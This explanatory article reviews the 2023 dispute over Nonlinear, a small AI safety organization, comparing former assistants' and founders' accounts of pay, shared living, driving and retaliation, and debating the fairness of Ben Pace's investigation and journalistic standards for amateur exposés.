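# The 2023 Nonlinear controversy and working conditions at small AI safety organizations

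## What Nonlinear was and how the dispute unfolded

Nonlinear is a small organization that Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded in 2021 to start and support projects on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked for the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, published the accounts of two people, under the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, who had traveled, lived and worked with the founders. They said that they were paid very little, that their work and home lives were not kept separate, and that they feared the founders would retaliate if they complained. The founders disputed most of this in a novel-length rebuttal in December 2023. People in the field have since disagreed about what happened and, separately, about how Pace conducted his investigation.

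Nearly everyone in the dispute belonged to effective altruism (EA) or worked close to it. EA is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and much early AI safety funding and staff came from it. The accounts, the rebuttal and most of the debate appeared on the EA Forum, where EA members argue in public, and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI with many of the same readers.

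### What Nonlinear did and who ran it

The founders first presented Nonlinear as a research and grantmaking organization. *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (2021), their launch post, described a plan to collect ideas for making AI safer in a spreadsheet, score them, look hard for reasons each might fail, and pay someone to carry out the ideas that remained. If nobody was working on an idea, Nonlinear would advertise for a team, perhaps offering as much as $200,000. Early commenters asked how two founders with no background in technical AI safety would judge such ideas. Nonlinear replied that it would stick to non-technical projects for the time being, such as finding personal assistants for leading safety researchers.

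Nonlinear's work ended up more varied than that. Ozy Brennan, a blogger who later reviewed the whole dispute, lists a podcast that turns forum posts into audio, prizes (mostly for blog posts on a set topic), and quick grants to charities left short of money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In April 2023, Woods and the two Spartz brothers announced the Nonlinear Network, a single application that went to more than 30 AI safety funders. Nonlinear was also an incubator, an organization that helps new projects start with advice, money or administration. Pace wrote that Alice was the only person to go through the incubator. Woods told Brennan that five people had, three of them at a recruiting agency called High Impact Recruiting, and Brennan thinks Pace got this wrong.

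Woods had co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps launch charities in global poverty and animal welfare. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, she founded four EA charities in all. Spartz made his money from the Harry Potter fan site MuggleNet, which he founded, and then from Dose, a digital media company.

Sources disagree about the role of Drew Spartz, Emerson's brother and the third member of the core group. Pace counted him among "the three Nonlinear cofounders." Emerson Spartz objected that Drew was not a cofounder and had joined full time only in April 2022, and Brennan lists him as an employee without a leadership role. In *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, the EA Forum's page of his comments, Pace agreed that his post had not made it clear enough that the central allegations were not about Drew.

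The core group lived together and moved between rented houses in different countries, once or twice a month by Pace's account. Some staff lived with them and the rest worked remotely. Pace counted two in-person employees, one remote employee and about four remote interns. Woods estimated that 21 people had worked for Nonlinear. Brennan counted at least 12 to 14, many of them unpaid, but declined to say which side was right because the answer depends heavily on whether volunteers count as employees.

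Pace reports that Nonlinear received two outside grants in 2022 from funders that support AI safety work: $15,000 from Open Philanthropy in January and $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the first half of the year. He says the main source of funding was Emerson Spartz's personal wealth. Nonlinear has described its funding differently. In the comments under *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (2022), by Woods, Spartz and Spartz, Drew Spartz wrote that Emerson gave six figures a year, alongside private donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm. Another reply on Nonlinear's behalf put Emerson's share below 10 percent.

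These statements may describe different years. In 2021 Nonlinear told a commenter that a single unnamed donor was paying for everything, and the large outside grants came later. Commenters put the Future Fund grant at $250,000, which brings the three known grants to about $864,000. A six-figure gift would then make up at least about a tenth of the total.

The founders first planned to run Nonlinear through Spartz Philanthropies, an inactive charity that Emerson Spartz had set up in 2018, but the US tax authority revoked the charity's tax exemption in 2021 over three years of missing filings. Nonlinear said on the EA Forum that it had filed for an extension and the agency had overlooked it. In the meantime, Rethink Charity served as Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that holds money and handles legal duties for a project without its own legal status. Nonlinear later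 set up a new nonprofit, Nonlinear, Inc.

### Why so much ran on references

AI safety was a small field, and the same people often appeared in different roles. Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, sat on Nonlinear's first board of advisers. Pace had met Woods once before the dispute, at an event in the Bahamas run by his employer. A new team has little track record to inspect, and an organization of five or ten people seldom has a personnel office to take complaints, so people ask others in the field what they know.

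Pace's employer, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and until 2023 also ran shared offices in Berkeley, California. For a while, part of Pace's job was to review applications to work in those offices. He read what applicants had written in public and contacted a few references he trusted.

Asking around works badly when the people who know most won't talk. People who fear losing a job or a grant give a vague warning or none at all, and whoever hears a vague warning can't check it or ask the accused to respond. A commenter in the 2022 thread added that people put off by an organization stop dealing with it, so they never collect the hard evidence that others will later ask for.

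The nearest thing to an official channel was the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handles complaints about people and organizations in the movement and advises funders and event organizers. Chana, a manager on the team, wrote in a 2023 reply to Pace that the team does not see pursuing justice as its mission, that it rarely publishes findings, and that requests for confidentiality often limit what it can do. Pace thought the team was better described as an "institutionalized whisper network" than as police. Four people he interviewed would talk only if he agreed not to share what they told him with the team. Chana agreed that the team was not like the police but rejected his suggestion that it rarely acts on what it hears.

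### From private complaints to public posts

Alice traveled with Nonlinear from November 2021 and began working for it some time in early 2022. Pace recalls Woods telling him on their call that she, Emerson and Drew would each give a different answer if asked when Alice became an employee. Chloe started in January 2022. Pace says Alice left in June and Chloe in July, while Woods says both left in June.

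From about the middle of that year, the Community Health team heard many of the concerns that Pace later published. The former staff did not want Nonlinear to learn that they had complained, which limited how far the team could seek the founders' side. When the EA Infrastructure Fund was considering a $73,000 grant to the recruiting agency that Nonlinear was incubating, a team member who knew of the complaints let the grant go ahead but required a written incubation contract, and the fund paid the agency directly. In 2023 the team also barred Nonlinear from giving talks about its work or hosting a recruiting table at EA conferences, although Woods ran a session on a personal topic at one in February.

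By then the complaints had reached the EA Forum. On November 13, 2022, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Woods and colleagues offered emergency grants of under $10,000 to people who had been counting on FTX money. An anonymous user replied that Woods and Emerson Spartz had a record of mistreating employees and interns and of not meeting obligations to them, including financial ones. The user called this gossip, much of it only vaguely remembered, but thought the overall picture was basically accurate.

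Woods answered within hours. She wrote that two employees had left, that one disgruntled former employee had been spreading the accusations widely, and that people hearing them secondhand could easily imagine more unhappy staff than there were. She offered to show bank records and recorded interviews to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two current interns and some former colleagues and acquaintances also wrote to vouch for the team. The accusations remained unresolved because the accuser had no specifics to share and Woods said she did not want to discuss former employees in public.

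Pace became involved in March 2023, when Woods and Drew Spartz applied to work from the Lightcone Offices for a week. The references Woods had listed were positive, but another contact told Pace about former employees who felt taken advantage of over salary and other things and were afraid to come forward. Pace allowed the visit because he thought people could easily abuse a system in which vague anonymous reports were enough for a ban. On March 7, a second person warned him. Pace wanted to post a one-paragraph notice in the office's chat channel, but held back when that person told him it could lead to reprisals against the former staff.

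The paragraph grew into six months of work. Pace interviewed ten to fifteen people who had dealt with Nonlinear. He put his time at 100 to 200 hours in the post and at about 320 in a later tally. He finished a first draft on June 15, and on August 30 he had written consent from Alice and Chloe, whom he promised $5,000 each. He didn't tell Nonlinear about the planned post until that Friday. The founders spoke with him for about three hours, asked for a week to assemble their evidence, and raised the possibility of a libel suit.

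Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* late on September 6, 2023. It is a long investigative write-up, and Pace had little experience of such work. It opens by cautioning readers that once he started looking in earnest, he searched for negative information about the founders and did not aim for a balanced picture.

On September 7 Woods replied with a short update that gave one example of the evidence Nonlinear planned to present, and within days Nonlinear said it disputed 85 of Pace's claims. By September 11 Chloe had added a long first-person comment, which Pace confirmed as genuine. As far as Brennan knows, Alice has made no public statement. On September 15 Pace posted his closing notes, a personal essay about why he had taken on the case, and said he would not investigate Nonlinear further.

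Nonlinear published its full response, *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023), on December 12. Woods is the main author of the claim-by-claim rebuttal, which includes screenshots, contracts, recordings and an appendix of about 200 pages. Brennan puts its total length at more than 70,000 words.

Two writers from outside both organizations then published their own assessments. TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer who follows online controversies professionally, criticized the investigation itself and judged Pace's article careless and destructive. Brennan reviewed the documents from both sides and found several factual errors in Pace's post. Brennan also found that Woods's reply repeatedly misrepresented what Pace and Chloe had said, but concluded that Pace and Woods agree on the general outline of events.

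### What happened afterwards

After Nonlinear replied, Pace announced that he was rechecking the two or three claims in the reply that most contradicted his post, and that he intended to publish the results. Nonlinear asked him to contact it for evidence during the recheck. He posted no results in his EA Forum comments, and in April 2026 the announcement was still among the newest entries on his page there. He may have written something on LessWrong, but no published recheck is known.

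When a commenter raised the possibility of a libel suit in 2023, Pace replied that he could not afford to defend one and cited odds of 13 percent from Manifold, a prediction market. The public exchange between the parties contains no report of a lawsuit and no ruling on the dispute by a court, labor agency or tax authority. This is fairly weak evidence that there was no legal or official action, because most of the exchange dates from 2023 and the parties could have settled a claim in private.

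The founders stayed in the field. In June 2025 Woods was a guest speaker at the first conference of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, by the group's British branch. She also kept posting to LessWrong. In August 2025, as KatWoods, she published advice on the most common mistakes people make when starting EA organizations, and a September post on eating meat drew 88 comments. Emerson Spartz's EA Forum profile still listed him as cofounder of Nonlinear in December 2025.

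Drew Spartz now runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI risk with more than 300,000 subscribers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), and spoke on a panel in Berkeley for content creators learning to cover the subject.

It is harder to establish what Nonlinear itself does in 2026. Through September 2025, the last new service Woods announced on LessWrong was the Nonlinear Network, in April 2023. No public account of Nonlinear's current staff, budget or projects has turned up.

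## Pay, shared living and power: the two accounts compared

Both sides agree that the founders covered Alice's and Chloe's housing, food and travel and paid each of them a cash stipend of $1,000 a month. They disagree about what the rest of the package was worth, how free Alice and Chloe were to refuse things, and whether the two had good reason to fear talking about it afterwards.

### The former employees' case

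Pace reports that the nonprofit never legally employed either of them. The money came from Emerson Spartz's personal funds, and most of it went directly to rent, groceries and travel. By Pace's account, neither knew which expenses Nonlinear would cover. They were unsure about medical bills, for example, so they looked for the cheapest option before asking. Alice had less than €1,000 in the bank for much of her last two months. The two usually knew nobody in the places where the group stayed, and they told Pace that the founders turned down requests for a separate Airbnb.

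Chloe wrote in her comment that the founders put staff in needlessly difficult situations and told them they could have anything they wanted if they negotiated cleverly enough. She saw this as the problem, more than the contract or the amount of money. She described needing to make three trips to a city half an hour's drive away. Expecting to hear that the drive wasn't worth anyone's time, she looked up tourist attractions there and pointed out that the city had the only store selling Emerson Spartz's favorite cereal. She said team members gave out "points" for this kind of negotiating and that everyone had an hourly value, with Emerson Spartz's the highest, followed by those of Woods, Drew Spartz, Alice and Chloe. She wrote that after leaving, she couldn't work for a few months and was terrified that Woods or Emerson Spartz would retaliate if she told people. She warned readers that she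 had little written evidence for these stories.

Pace condensed his own conclusions into four claims and gave each a probability:

- 95% that Emerson Spartz's tactics in conflicts are more vicious and adversarial than those of 99% of people in EA and AI safety.
- 85% that Alice and Chloe depended on their bosses, financially, socially and legally, more than staff at any other organization he knew of in the field (except some FTX staff).
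- 90% that both ran physical and legal risks they strongly regretted, came away emotionally hurt and financially worse off, gained almost nothing professionally, and needed several months to recover.
- 85% that both had credible reason to be very scared of retaliation if they spoke, far more than at any other organization in the field.

These figures express Pace's personal confidence, which he reached after searching for negative information. He suggested that readers first guess how bad the worst credible facts he could find would look, then change their minds only to the extent that the post was worse or better than they had guessed. The 90% also seems high for a claim that joins at least five statements about two people, since it can't be more probable than the least certain of them. One of those statements, that Chloe ended up financially worse off, depends on how one values her housing.

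The first claim rests largely on stories that Emerson Spartz told staff and visitors about old business disputes. One person told Pace that Spartz had talked about hiring someone to stalk an opponent. Spartz denied saying he would do that, and thought he had probably been describing what other people might do. He told Pace he picked his most cutthroat stories, and sometimes played up the harshness, to toughen up naive EAs. This explanation is plausible, but an employee who heard the stories couldn't know which parts he had played up.

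### The founders' case

Nonlinear responds that Chloe got the job it had offered her. The founders have the work contract they sent her and recordings of her interviews, which cover both the pay and the assistant work. They valued the package at about $70,000 a year, for an entry-level job at a charity, and set aside a quarter of her working time for professional development. When Alice asked for cash instead, about three months into her job, they agreed and let her choose the amount, which she set at $72,000 a year. They also say that Alice and Chloe were rarely alone, since guests came constantly and staff could invite their own.

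Nonlinear writes that everyone who worked for it in the year and a half after Alice and Chloe left gave it an overall positive review. Minh, an intern from September 2022 to April 2023, reported having a great time but largely assumed that Alice and Chloe were telling the truth. This is decent evidence that the founders don't treat everyone badly, but weaker evidence about the first half of 2022, because Minh worked remotely and didn't live with the founders as Alice and Chloe did.

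Much of the founders' case depends on Alice being unreliable. They say she has a record of false accusations, and they published personal information about her to support this. Pace reports that some visitors doubted Alice's word, though he found her willing to share texts and bank records, and that almost nobody he spoke to doubted Chloe's word. Brennan points out that Woods gave no evidence for the most serious charges against Alice. Most of the disputes below don't depend on Alice's word alone, because the relevant facts come from Chloe, the published messages or the founders themselves.

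Nonlinear concedes that Emerson Spartz snapped at Chloe on a travel day and should have apologized at once, and that Woods let three weeks pass after a conference without properly discussing work with Alice. The founders have stopped living with employees, dropped the pay structure, and now prefer assistants who have done the job before. They regard these as lessons about fit and still reject nearly all of the accusations.

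### What the package was worth

A stipend of $1,000 a month comes to $12,000 a year. Nonlinear valued the rest of the package at about $58,000 of in-kind compensation, meaning housing, food, travel or other goods provided instead of money. By that estimate, about 83 percent of the package was in kind. Chloe stayed for about five months, so at the same rates she would have received about $5,000 in cash and $24,000 in kind.

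Pace wrote that Chloe's salary was "verbally agreed to come out to around $75k/year," and Woods later told him the figure they had discussed was $70,000. Nonlinear says this was only an estimate, and that it had promised to pay for everything, with no plan to make the spending add up to a set amount. Readers of the interview transcript disagreed about whether the $70,000 included the stipend. If it didn't, the total was $82,000.

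Brennan went through the spending records that the founders published. Nonlinear was on track to spend $70,000 to $75,000 a year on each of the two, so the estimate was about right as a measure of cost. But the columns don't add up properly, and the founders don't seem to have kept track while the two were there. Brennan found that about a quarter of the spending on Chloe was for things she needed to do her job, and about a third was rent. Applied to $70,000, and assuming that the total includes the stipend, those shares give roughly this:

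| Part of Chloe's package | Share | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash stipend | 17% | $12,000 |
| Flights, car, laptop and phone | 25% | $17,500 |
| Rent | 33% | $23,300 |
| Food, outings and everything else | 25% | $17,200 |

Employers normally pay for work flights and work laptops without calling them salary. Without the second row, the package falls to $52,500. This may remove slightly too much, because Nonlinear let Chloe keep the laptop, and a one-time purchase makes up a larger share of five months of accounts than of a full year's. But Chloe wrote that she hadn't initiated the purchase, and that Emerson Spartz later told her it had made her January salary higher. Nobody had mentioned the laptop when they discussed her pay.

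Rent is harder to judge. Chloe had to live somewhere, so free housing was worth something to her, but not necessarily what it cost. If she would otherwise have rented a room for $10,000 a year, living in a villa saved her $10,000. The founders also benefited from having their assistant in the house. A professional nanny who commented under Nonlinear's reply said that live-in nannies take only slightly lower pay in return for room and board, because families value the arrangement more than nannies do. The nanny added that professionals charge for travel time on trips and usually ask for a daily allowance on top of their full hourly rate.

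The founders judged the pay by what they spent and the life it provided, which included tropical beaches and leading AI safety people as house guests. They compared the job to the EA Hotel, which gives people working on EA projects free room and board and very little cash. Emerson Spartz also said that Woods had lived on $12,000 a year in total for most of her charity career. By those standards, $12,000 with all expenses paid is generous.

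Alice and Chloe focused on the small part of their compensation that they controlled. An employee can save cash, give it to a relative or spend it on a flight home, but usually can't swap a benefit the employer buys for something else. As Brennan puts it, someone who offers to buy you a music festival ticket won't usually pay for your next four movie tickets instead. Nonlinear believes Chloe saved her whole stipend, which may be true, but a commenter under Brennan's review noted that renting her own place would have used up nearly all of it.

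Both sides say Alice received about $8,000 in cash in total, but the founders date her first payment to February and she dates it to April. She told Pace that she got nothing for five months, then about $1,000 a month for two months, then about $6,000 after she quit. That last sum is one month's pay at $72,000 a year, the salary she set for herself, so that salary may have lasted only about a month.

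The founders say they always paid on time, but Brennan found from the founders' own screenshots that Alice received her April stipend in mid-June, apparently after a delay in verification, and her May stipend in July. The founders also owed her about $2,900 when she left, which they paid promptly. They say this was for expenses she hadn't claimed, and that she had other income and didn't depend on them financially.

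### Living apart, chores and outside contact

Pace wrote that the two "were not able to live apart from the family unit," meaning the founders' household. Nonlinear replied that Alice spent two of her four months of work living elsewhere, one with her family and the other in FTX condos. Pace's sentence is therefore wrong if taken literally. Brennan thinks Pace meant that Nonlinear refused to pay for a separate Airbnb, which Woods hasn't disputed. Alice's time away doesn't refute that complaint. The founders counted the rent on her empty rooms as money spent on her in the accounts.

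The documents support the founders' account of household chores, at least for Chloe. She and Alice told Pace that they had to do all the menial work because the founders considered their time less valuable, and that this felt demeaning. The founders say they hired an assistant so that they could spend more time on AI safety. Brennan confirms that the job ad didn't mention cleaning, but also that Woods and Chloe agreed on it in the interview. Nonlinear puts assistant work at about 10 percent of Chloe's time, citing her own time tracking. Brennan puts housekeeping alone at five to ten hours a week, or 12 to 25 percent of a 40-hour week. The founders say that Alice was still a friend staying rent-free when she complained about chores, and that they told her she could stop.

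Chloe had agreed to do chores, but that agreement left unclear when she was off duty. She says that on one day off, Emerson Spartz asked her to organize a trip to another island. She had less than an hour to check passport and entry rules for seven people, book the ferry and get everyone there. Then she called about ten rental companies looking for an all-terrain vehicle while the others sat in a café. Nonlinear calls this one hour of work for an outing she could enjoy too, and says it never happened again after she complained. Chloe recalls that Woods agreed it wasn't okay, but that they never found a real solution.

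Brennan argues that Chloe was an assistant, friend and housemate at once, and that the ambiguity rarely worked in her favor. She worked while her friends relaxed on outings that were then counted as a perk of her job. Woods answered that people who want clear boundaries should apply to a bureaucracy, not a tiny nomadic startup.

The two also told Pace that the founders advised them to avoid "low value people," including their families and locals. Nonlinear calls this false. Its evidence includes a guest policy Chloe wrote, which encouraged staff to invite friends and family, and messages in which Woods urged Alice to call her family regularly. One of Chloe's guests stayed for two of her five months, with rent and groceries paid.

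This is good evidence that the founders did not ban outside contact, but they confirm part of the complaint. They advised Alice to move a family visit because leading people in AI safety would be staying at the house, and to spend less time with "random bartenders" and more with prominent EAs. They say she had asked how to increase her impact. Brennan adds that most of the evidence of a busy social life concerns other EAs, so the two may have been complaining about isolation from everyone else. Both sides accept that the founders ranked people by how useful they were to know and gave advice accordingly, but they disagree about how much pressure came with the advice.

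### Driving and the request to carry medicine

Chloe couldn't drive when Nonlinear hired her. Pace reports that she found out the job involved daily driving only after she had flown out. He reports that Drew Spartz taught her to drive, but that she then found she couldn't get a license in Puerto Rico. By her account, the founders strongly encouraged her to drive without one, and she did so for one to two months, stopping after a minor collision with a street post.

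Nonlinear replies that she was keen to learn to drive, that they told her many times she didn't have to, and that they would have paid for Ubers. They add that she started driving again, unprompted, about a week after she stopped. Pace had written that she risked jail. Brennan lists this as one of Pace's errors, since the penalty was a $50 fine.

Everyone agrees that Chloe drove without a license and that the founders knew. She wrote that she was excited to learn, partly because she was tired of negotiating for rides. Brennan accepts that Woods didn't mean to pressure her, but thinks Chloe had no realistic alternative in a rural area with poor transit and unreliable Ubers. Brennan blames Nonlinear for giving a job with regular driving to someone who couldn't drive. That criticism seems right whether Chloe drove every day, as she says, or once a week for groceries, as Woods says.

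The two accounts sound least alike on what Woods asked Alice to bring back from a trip. Pace wrote that Woods asked for "a variety of illegal drugs", some recreational and some for productivity, and that the founders dismissed Alice's worries about the risk. Nonlinear says that Woods asked for antibiotics and one pack of a stimulant medicine from a pharmacy, believing that neither needed a prescription there. Its screenshots show that request, and show Woods telling Alice not to worry about it when a prescription turned out to be necessary.

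The screenshots don't resolve every dispute. After his call with the founders, Pace summarized their position, writing that they had asked Alice for "productivity-related and recreational drugs." Emerson Spartz called it a "Good summary!" but added that some points needed clarifying and that the draft contained dozens of false claims. Pace left out that addition. Chloe wrote separately that Woods had told her to buy cannabis in countries where it is illegal, and that she had refused. According to Brennan, Woods hasn't denied this.

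Even the founders' version has a legal problem, because, as Brennan points out, carrying such stimulants over the US border without a prescription is a felony, wherever one buys them. Brennan thinks Woods didn't know this, which would explain why she published the messages in her own defense.

### Who controlled the project's money

Alice told Pace she stayed as long as she did because she expected to become financially independent once her incubated project launched with $100,000 raised from FTX. In Alice's last month, Woods told her the money would stay in Nonlinear's account and she would have to ask for it. Alice says she quit because of this.

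The founders say the project, called the Productivity Fund, never belonged to Alice. It had a budget of about $240,000, and she managed it as an employee, attending Nonlinear's weekly meetings and claiming her expenses from the organization. They say they gave her almost complete control over spending within the project's scope. They also accuse her of secretly opening a separate bank account and trying to move the money there, though they don't think she meant harm.

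Clara Collier, who runs the magazine *Asterisk* under a fiscal sponsor, told Brennan that all of this would be just as normal for an independent project under a sponsor. Collier had full control of the magazine but reported to the sponsor's chief executive. Woods had also told Alice that the project might become independent in about six months. Brennan concludes only that Alice could reasonably have thought the project belonged to her.

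The two sides may be talking about different money. Pace told Brennan that FTX had given Nonlinear four grants of $100,000 for incubated charities, and that Alice expected one of them. Woods's reply covers only the $240,000. A one-page agreement on who owned the project and who could spend its money would probably have prevented this dispute.

### Woods's texts to Alice

Pace published texts that Woods sent Alice after she quit. In the first set, sent before Alice received her final pay, Woods offered help with "basic survival stuff" such as housing if Alice would "commit to not saying bad things about us to them." A few months later, Woods wrote that Alice was speaking badly of her behind her back, and that if Woods did the same, Alice's career in EA "would be over in a few Dm's." Pace read this as a veiled threat. He called it a red line for working with anyone, because it discourages people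 from reporting harm.

Nonlinear doesn't deny the texts but describes them as self-defense. In its account, Alice had been spreading damaging falsehoods for months and had refused several offers to talk. Woods asked her to stop, warning that she would otherwise have to tell her own side. The founders argue that a warning is fairer than going public unannounced. They also see a double standard when people call it brave for a junior person to share a bad experience but retaliation for a senior person to do so.

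Woods was entitled to correct false statements, and some people who had talked to Alice did come away believing that Nonlinear had paid her nothing or only $500. But the wording of the first offer is hard to reconcile with the founders' reading. They told Pace that they had offered Alice rooms with friends if she promised not to tell those friends lies. The condition in the text was that she not say "bad things," which would have covered true complaints as well. This probably wasn't a slip, because when Woods met Pace in March 2023, she described the same bargain as a general policy toward employees, in which neither side says bad things about the other.

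The founders also point out that Alice and Chloe criticized them privately for a year and a half, and that the lawsuits and stalkers the two feared never came. But Alice could also fear for her job and funding prospects, because Woods told Pace at the same meeting that she gave Alice negative references and advised people not to hire or fund her. Woods may well have believed that Alice deserved this. As far as the published material shows, Chloe received no such texts, and Woods told Pace that Chloe was "fine." Chloe's fear came from what she had seen and heard while living with the founders, so it is harder to check than Alice's.

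## Was the investigation fair?

To protect his sources from retaliation, Pace didn't tell Nonlinear's founders for almost six months that he planned to publish. He then gave them five days' notice and refused their request for another week. Critics think the post was unreliable because the founders were asked to respond so late and given so little time. Pace's employer, Lightcone, thinks it could never have published the post under the critics' rules.

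### How Pace gathered his evidence

In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), Pace wrote that from the first day he had wanted to share some credible allegations openly, but that at almost every step someone gave him a good reason not to. Alice and Chloe wanted accusations that people would take seriously. They expected a weak post to leave them worse off than no post, because readers would not care and Nonlinear would quietly turn employers against them. Pace had not known either of them, so he felt he had to investigate at length before he could vouch for what they said.

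Pace spent more than 30 hours on interviews and, by his own final tally, roughly 320 hours on the whole investigation. Others at Lightcone helped, and Oliver Habryka, who runs it, put the total for the whole staff at somewhat over 1,000 hours. The founders got three hours on one call, plus the 30 to 40 minutes that Woods had spent with Pace in March. Pace's list of possible next steps from that month included hearing Emerson Spartz's side. He added that he was confused about what he could ask, given his promises of confidentiality, that would give the founders "a fair shake."

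Pace planned to pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money after publication. He described the payments as compensation for their courage, the dozens of hours they had spent explaining their experiences, and their permission to publish. TracingWoodgrains noted in *Effective Aspersions* (2023) that most mainstream American newspapers ban paying sources because it creates conflicts of interest and makes the information less credible, though more European outlets allow it. Pace disclosed the payments, so readers could take them into account. But if Alice and Chloe knew about the money beforehand, it gave them a reason not to withdraw despite their reluctance.

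### The last five days

Pace held a call with the founders about 60 hours before he published the post. They told him that his list of concerns contained exaggerations and fabrications. Emerson Spartz later complained that Pace had raised only some of the accusations on the call, and had sent the draft on the day of publication, when the founders were traveling with poor internet. Habryka says Lightcone had sent them a list of the relevant claims.

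Spencer Greenberg, the podcast host and Nonlinear adviser, saw a nearly final draft on the last day and found two errors he considered serious. Pace had blamed Emerson Spartz for bad employee reviews of his former company that were written years after he left, and hurried to correct this. The second error was in a story about vegan food. About two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted the story, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text. Habryka later wrote that 24 hours' notice would have been enough, and maybe even 12. Greenberg could hardly have given that much notice because he had received the draft the same day.

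Emerson Spartz emailed Habryka that Nonlinear intended to sue Pace and Lightcone for libel if they published the post "as is."

### Why Lightcone refused to wait

Habryka mainly argued that the days between notice and publication are dangerous for sources. The accused can pressure them, and the sources have no public post to show an employer or a friend who asks what is going on. Five to ten sources and witnesses had planned around the publication date. Habryka also thought that some people are so good at disarming critics that an author who promises to consult them may never publish. He had kept his own worries about FTX largely to himself, and considers that one of the worst mistakes of his career. Many readers agreed with him, including a plurality in a forum poll on whether Pace was right not to delay.

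The danger to sources is a serious reason to keep the notice period short, but it doesn't explain why the period had to end on September 6. The founders had known since Friday, so they could already have applied pressure. Habryka guessed that they had made dozens of calls to the sources, which Emerson Spartz denied. Pace had finished a first draft eleven weeks before Alice and Chloe gave their consent. If he had agreed with them on a date one week later, he could have kept his promise to them and given the founders the week they wanted.

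Habryka also said that waiting a week would mean losing about 40 hours of productive time, because it is so hard to concentrate on anything else. That seems small compared with the 1,000 hours Lightcone had already spent.

### What earlier checking would have changed

TracingWoodgrains argues that how many hours Pace spent matters less than whom he spent them with, because most of the central claims concern times when only five people were present, and Pace heard three of the five last. The argument is somewhat overstated, since the founders say guests came constantly, and Pace interviewed some visitors. But visitors couldn't show him the founders' private messages or accounts.

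The simplest example is Nonlinear's size. Pace counted far fewer staff and incubated people than Woods did. TracingWoodgrains calls this a minor error that one question to the founders would have exposed. Habryka replied that Nonlinear never had anything like 21 employees at once, which is probably true, but Pace's sentence was about everyone who had worked there. Asking would have let Pace print both numbers and explain the difference, though it wouldn't have settled the count.

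The vegan food story did more damage. Pace reported Alice's account that, when she needed others to fetch food for her, nobody in the house would go out for vegan food, so she barely ate for two days. He added that the founders disputed this and said they had bought her vegan burgers, which Alice denied receiving. The day after publication, Woods posted messages in which the founders offered Alice the vegan food in the house and said they would get her more. According to Woods, Pace had seen the first set of these before he published. Habryka later agreed that the claim as written was substantially incorrect. The remaining complaint is much smaller. TracingWoodgrains says that on one of the days, the others wanted to go to a Mexican restaurant with few vegan options instead of picking up a vegan burger.

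Printing the founders' denial was not enough here. It left readers to choose whom to trust, when the messages could have settled the question. *Nonlinear's Evidence* makes a similar complaint about pay. Pace withdrew the claim that Nonlinear had failed to pay Alice and Chloe, but the founders say he left references to it in the post. In one such passage, he quoted a warning he received in March and added a note that its description of the pay wasn't entirely accurate.

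An extra week would probably have been enough to fix the clearest errors, but not to resolve everything. TracingWoodgrains lists eight passages as avoidable, unambiguous falsehoods, but concedes that one of them, about the project's money, is not technically false. Another, that Alice had to wait for pay, has some support in the founders' screenshots. Woods said that refuting the vegan food story alone took hours. At three hours per claim, the 85 claims that Nonlinear disputed would have taken three people about two weeks, and its full reply took more than three months.

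Pace relied on his opening warning that the post was one-sided. Greenberg doubted that warnings or later corrections can undo a false impression, because most people remember only the original claim. One LessWrong reader tried Pace's exercise of guessing beforehand how bad the post would be. The reader expected vague complaints about an abusive atmosphere and found the allegations far more specific and serious. After Nonlinear replied in December, the reader concluded that the allegation of fraud or negligence over pay was false. The exercise can correct for an author who selects only bad facts, but not for false claims.

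In *A note on EA posts as (amateur) investigative journalism* (2023), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that amateurs should follow journalists' standards as closely as they can, because journalists learned them from centuries of bitter experience. He asked whether Pace had training, an editor, a fact-checking team or legal advice, and whether the accused had enough time to respond. Pace admitted his inexperience, but answered that he had also been inexperienced when he first ran an office, a web forum and a conference. Another commenter objected that nobody would have written the post under Miller's standards, and that professional codes often exist to protect the professionals. This is a good objection to requiring an editor and a lawyer, but a weaker one to giving the accused another week, which takes no staff or training.

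### What three journalists advised

Habryka challenged TracingWoodgrains to ask any experienced investigative reporter whether his demands were realistic. The two wrote a hypothetical together and recorded their opposite predictions. In it, a writer who has spent six months on an exposé gives the accused seven days' notice. The sources fear retribution and have asked for a fixed publication date. The accused call several points libelous, ask for another week and eventually threaten to sue. Two hours before publication, a third party offers inconclusive evidence against one statement. The question is whether the writer should publish or wait.

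Three journalists answered, none of whom knew about the real dispute. Katie Herzog said she would delay publication, because accuracy comes first whether or not anyone threatens to sue. Jesse Singal said it depended on how well the accused could support their objections. He would press them for specifics, which he thought they should be able to provide fairly quickly, and would not let them delay publication indefinitely. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* said she would be very wary of promising sources a date, and wouldn't let a deadline push her into publishing a story she wasn't happy with. But she considered the request for more time a judgment call, since the accused sometimes use a delay to publish their own version first.

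TracingWoodgrains later told Habryka that all of the journalists disagreed with Lightcone's decision. That is true of Herzog and mostly true of Lewis, but Singal's answer was conditional. Herzog and Singal are also TracingWoodgrains's bosses. But the hypothetical was more favorable to Pace than the facts, because the real founders had five days' notice. Singal's advice would have suited this case. Pace could have picked the two or three most damaging claims and asked for the founders' evidence on those within a day or two, which would probably have caught the problem with the vegan food story.

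### How to check without exposing sources

Greenberg said he would have given Nonlinear exactly one week to disprove claims and then published no matter what. His project to repeat published psychology studies similarly gives the original authors at least a week to point out errors, but doesn't let them stop the release.

A fixed deadline prevents endless delay but still leaves sources exposed to pressure from the accused in the meantime. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime EA writer, proposed a way to protect them. The author and the sources would first agree on a final draft. The author would then show it to the accused and announce that, until publication, he will ignore any request from the sources to withdraw a claim, so the accused would have nothing to gain by pressuring them.

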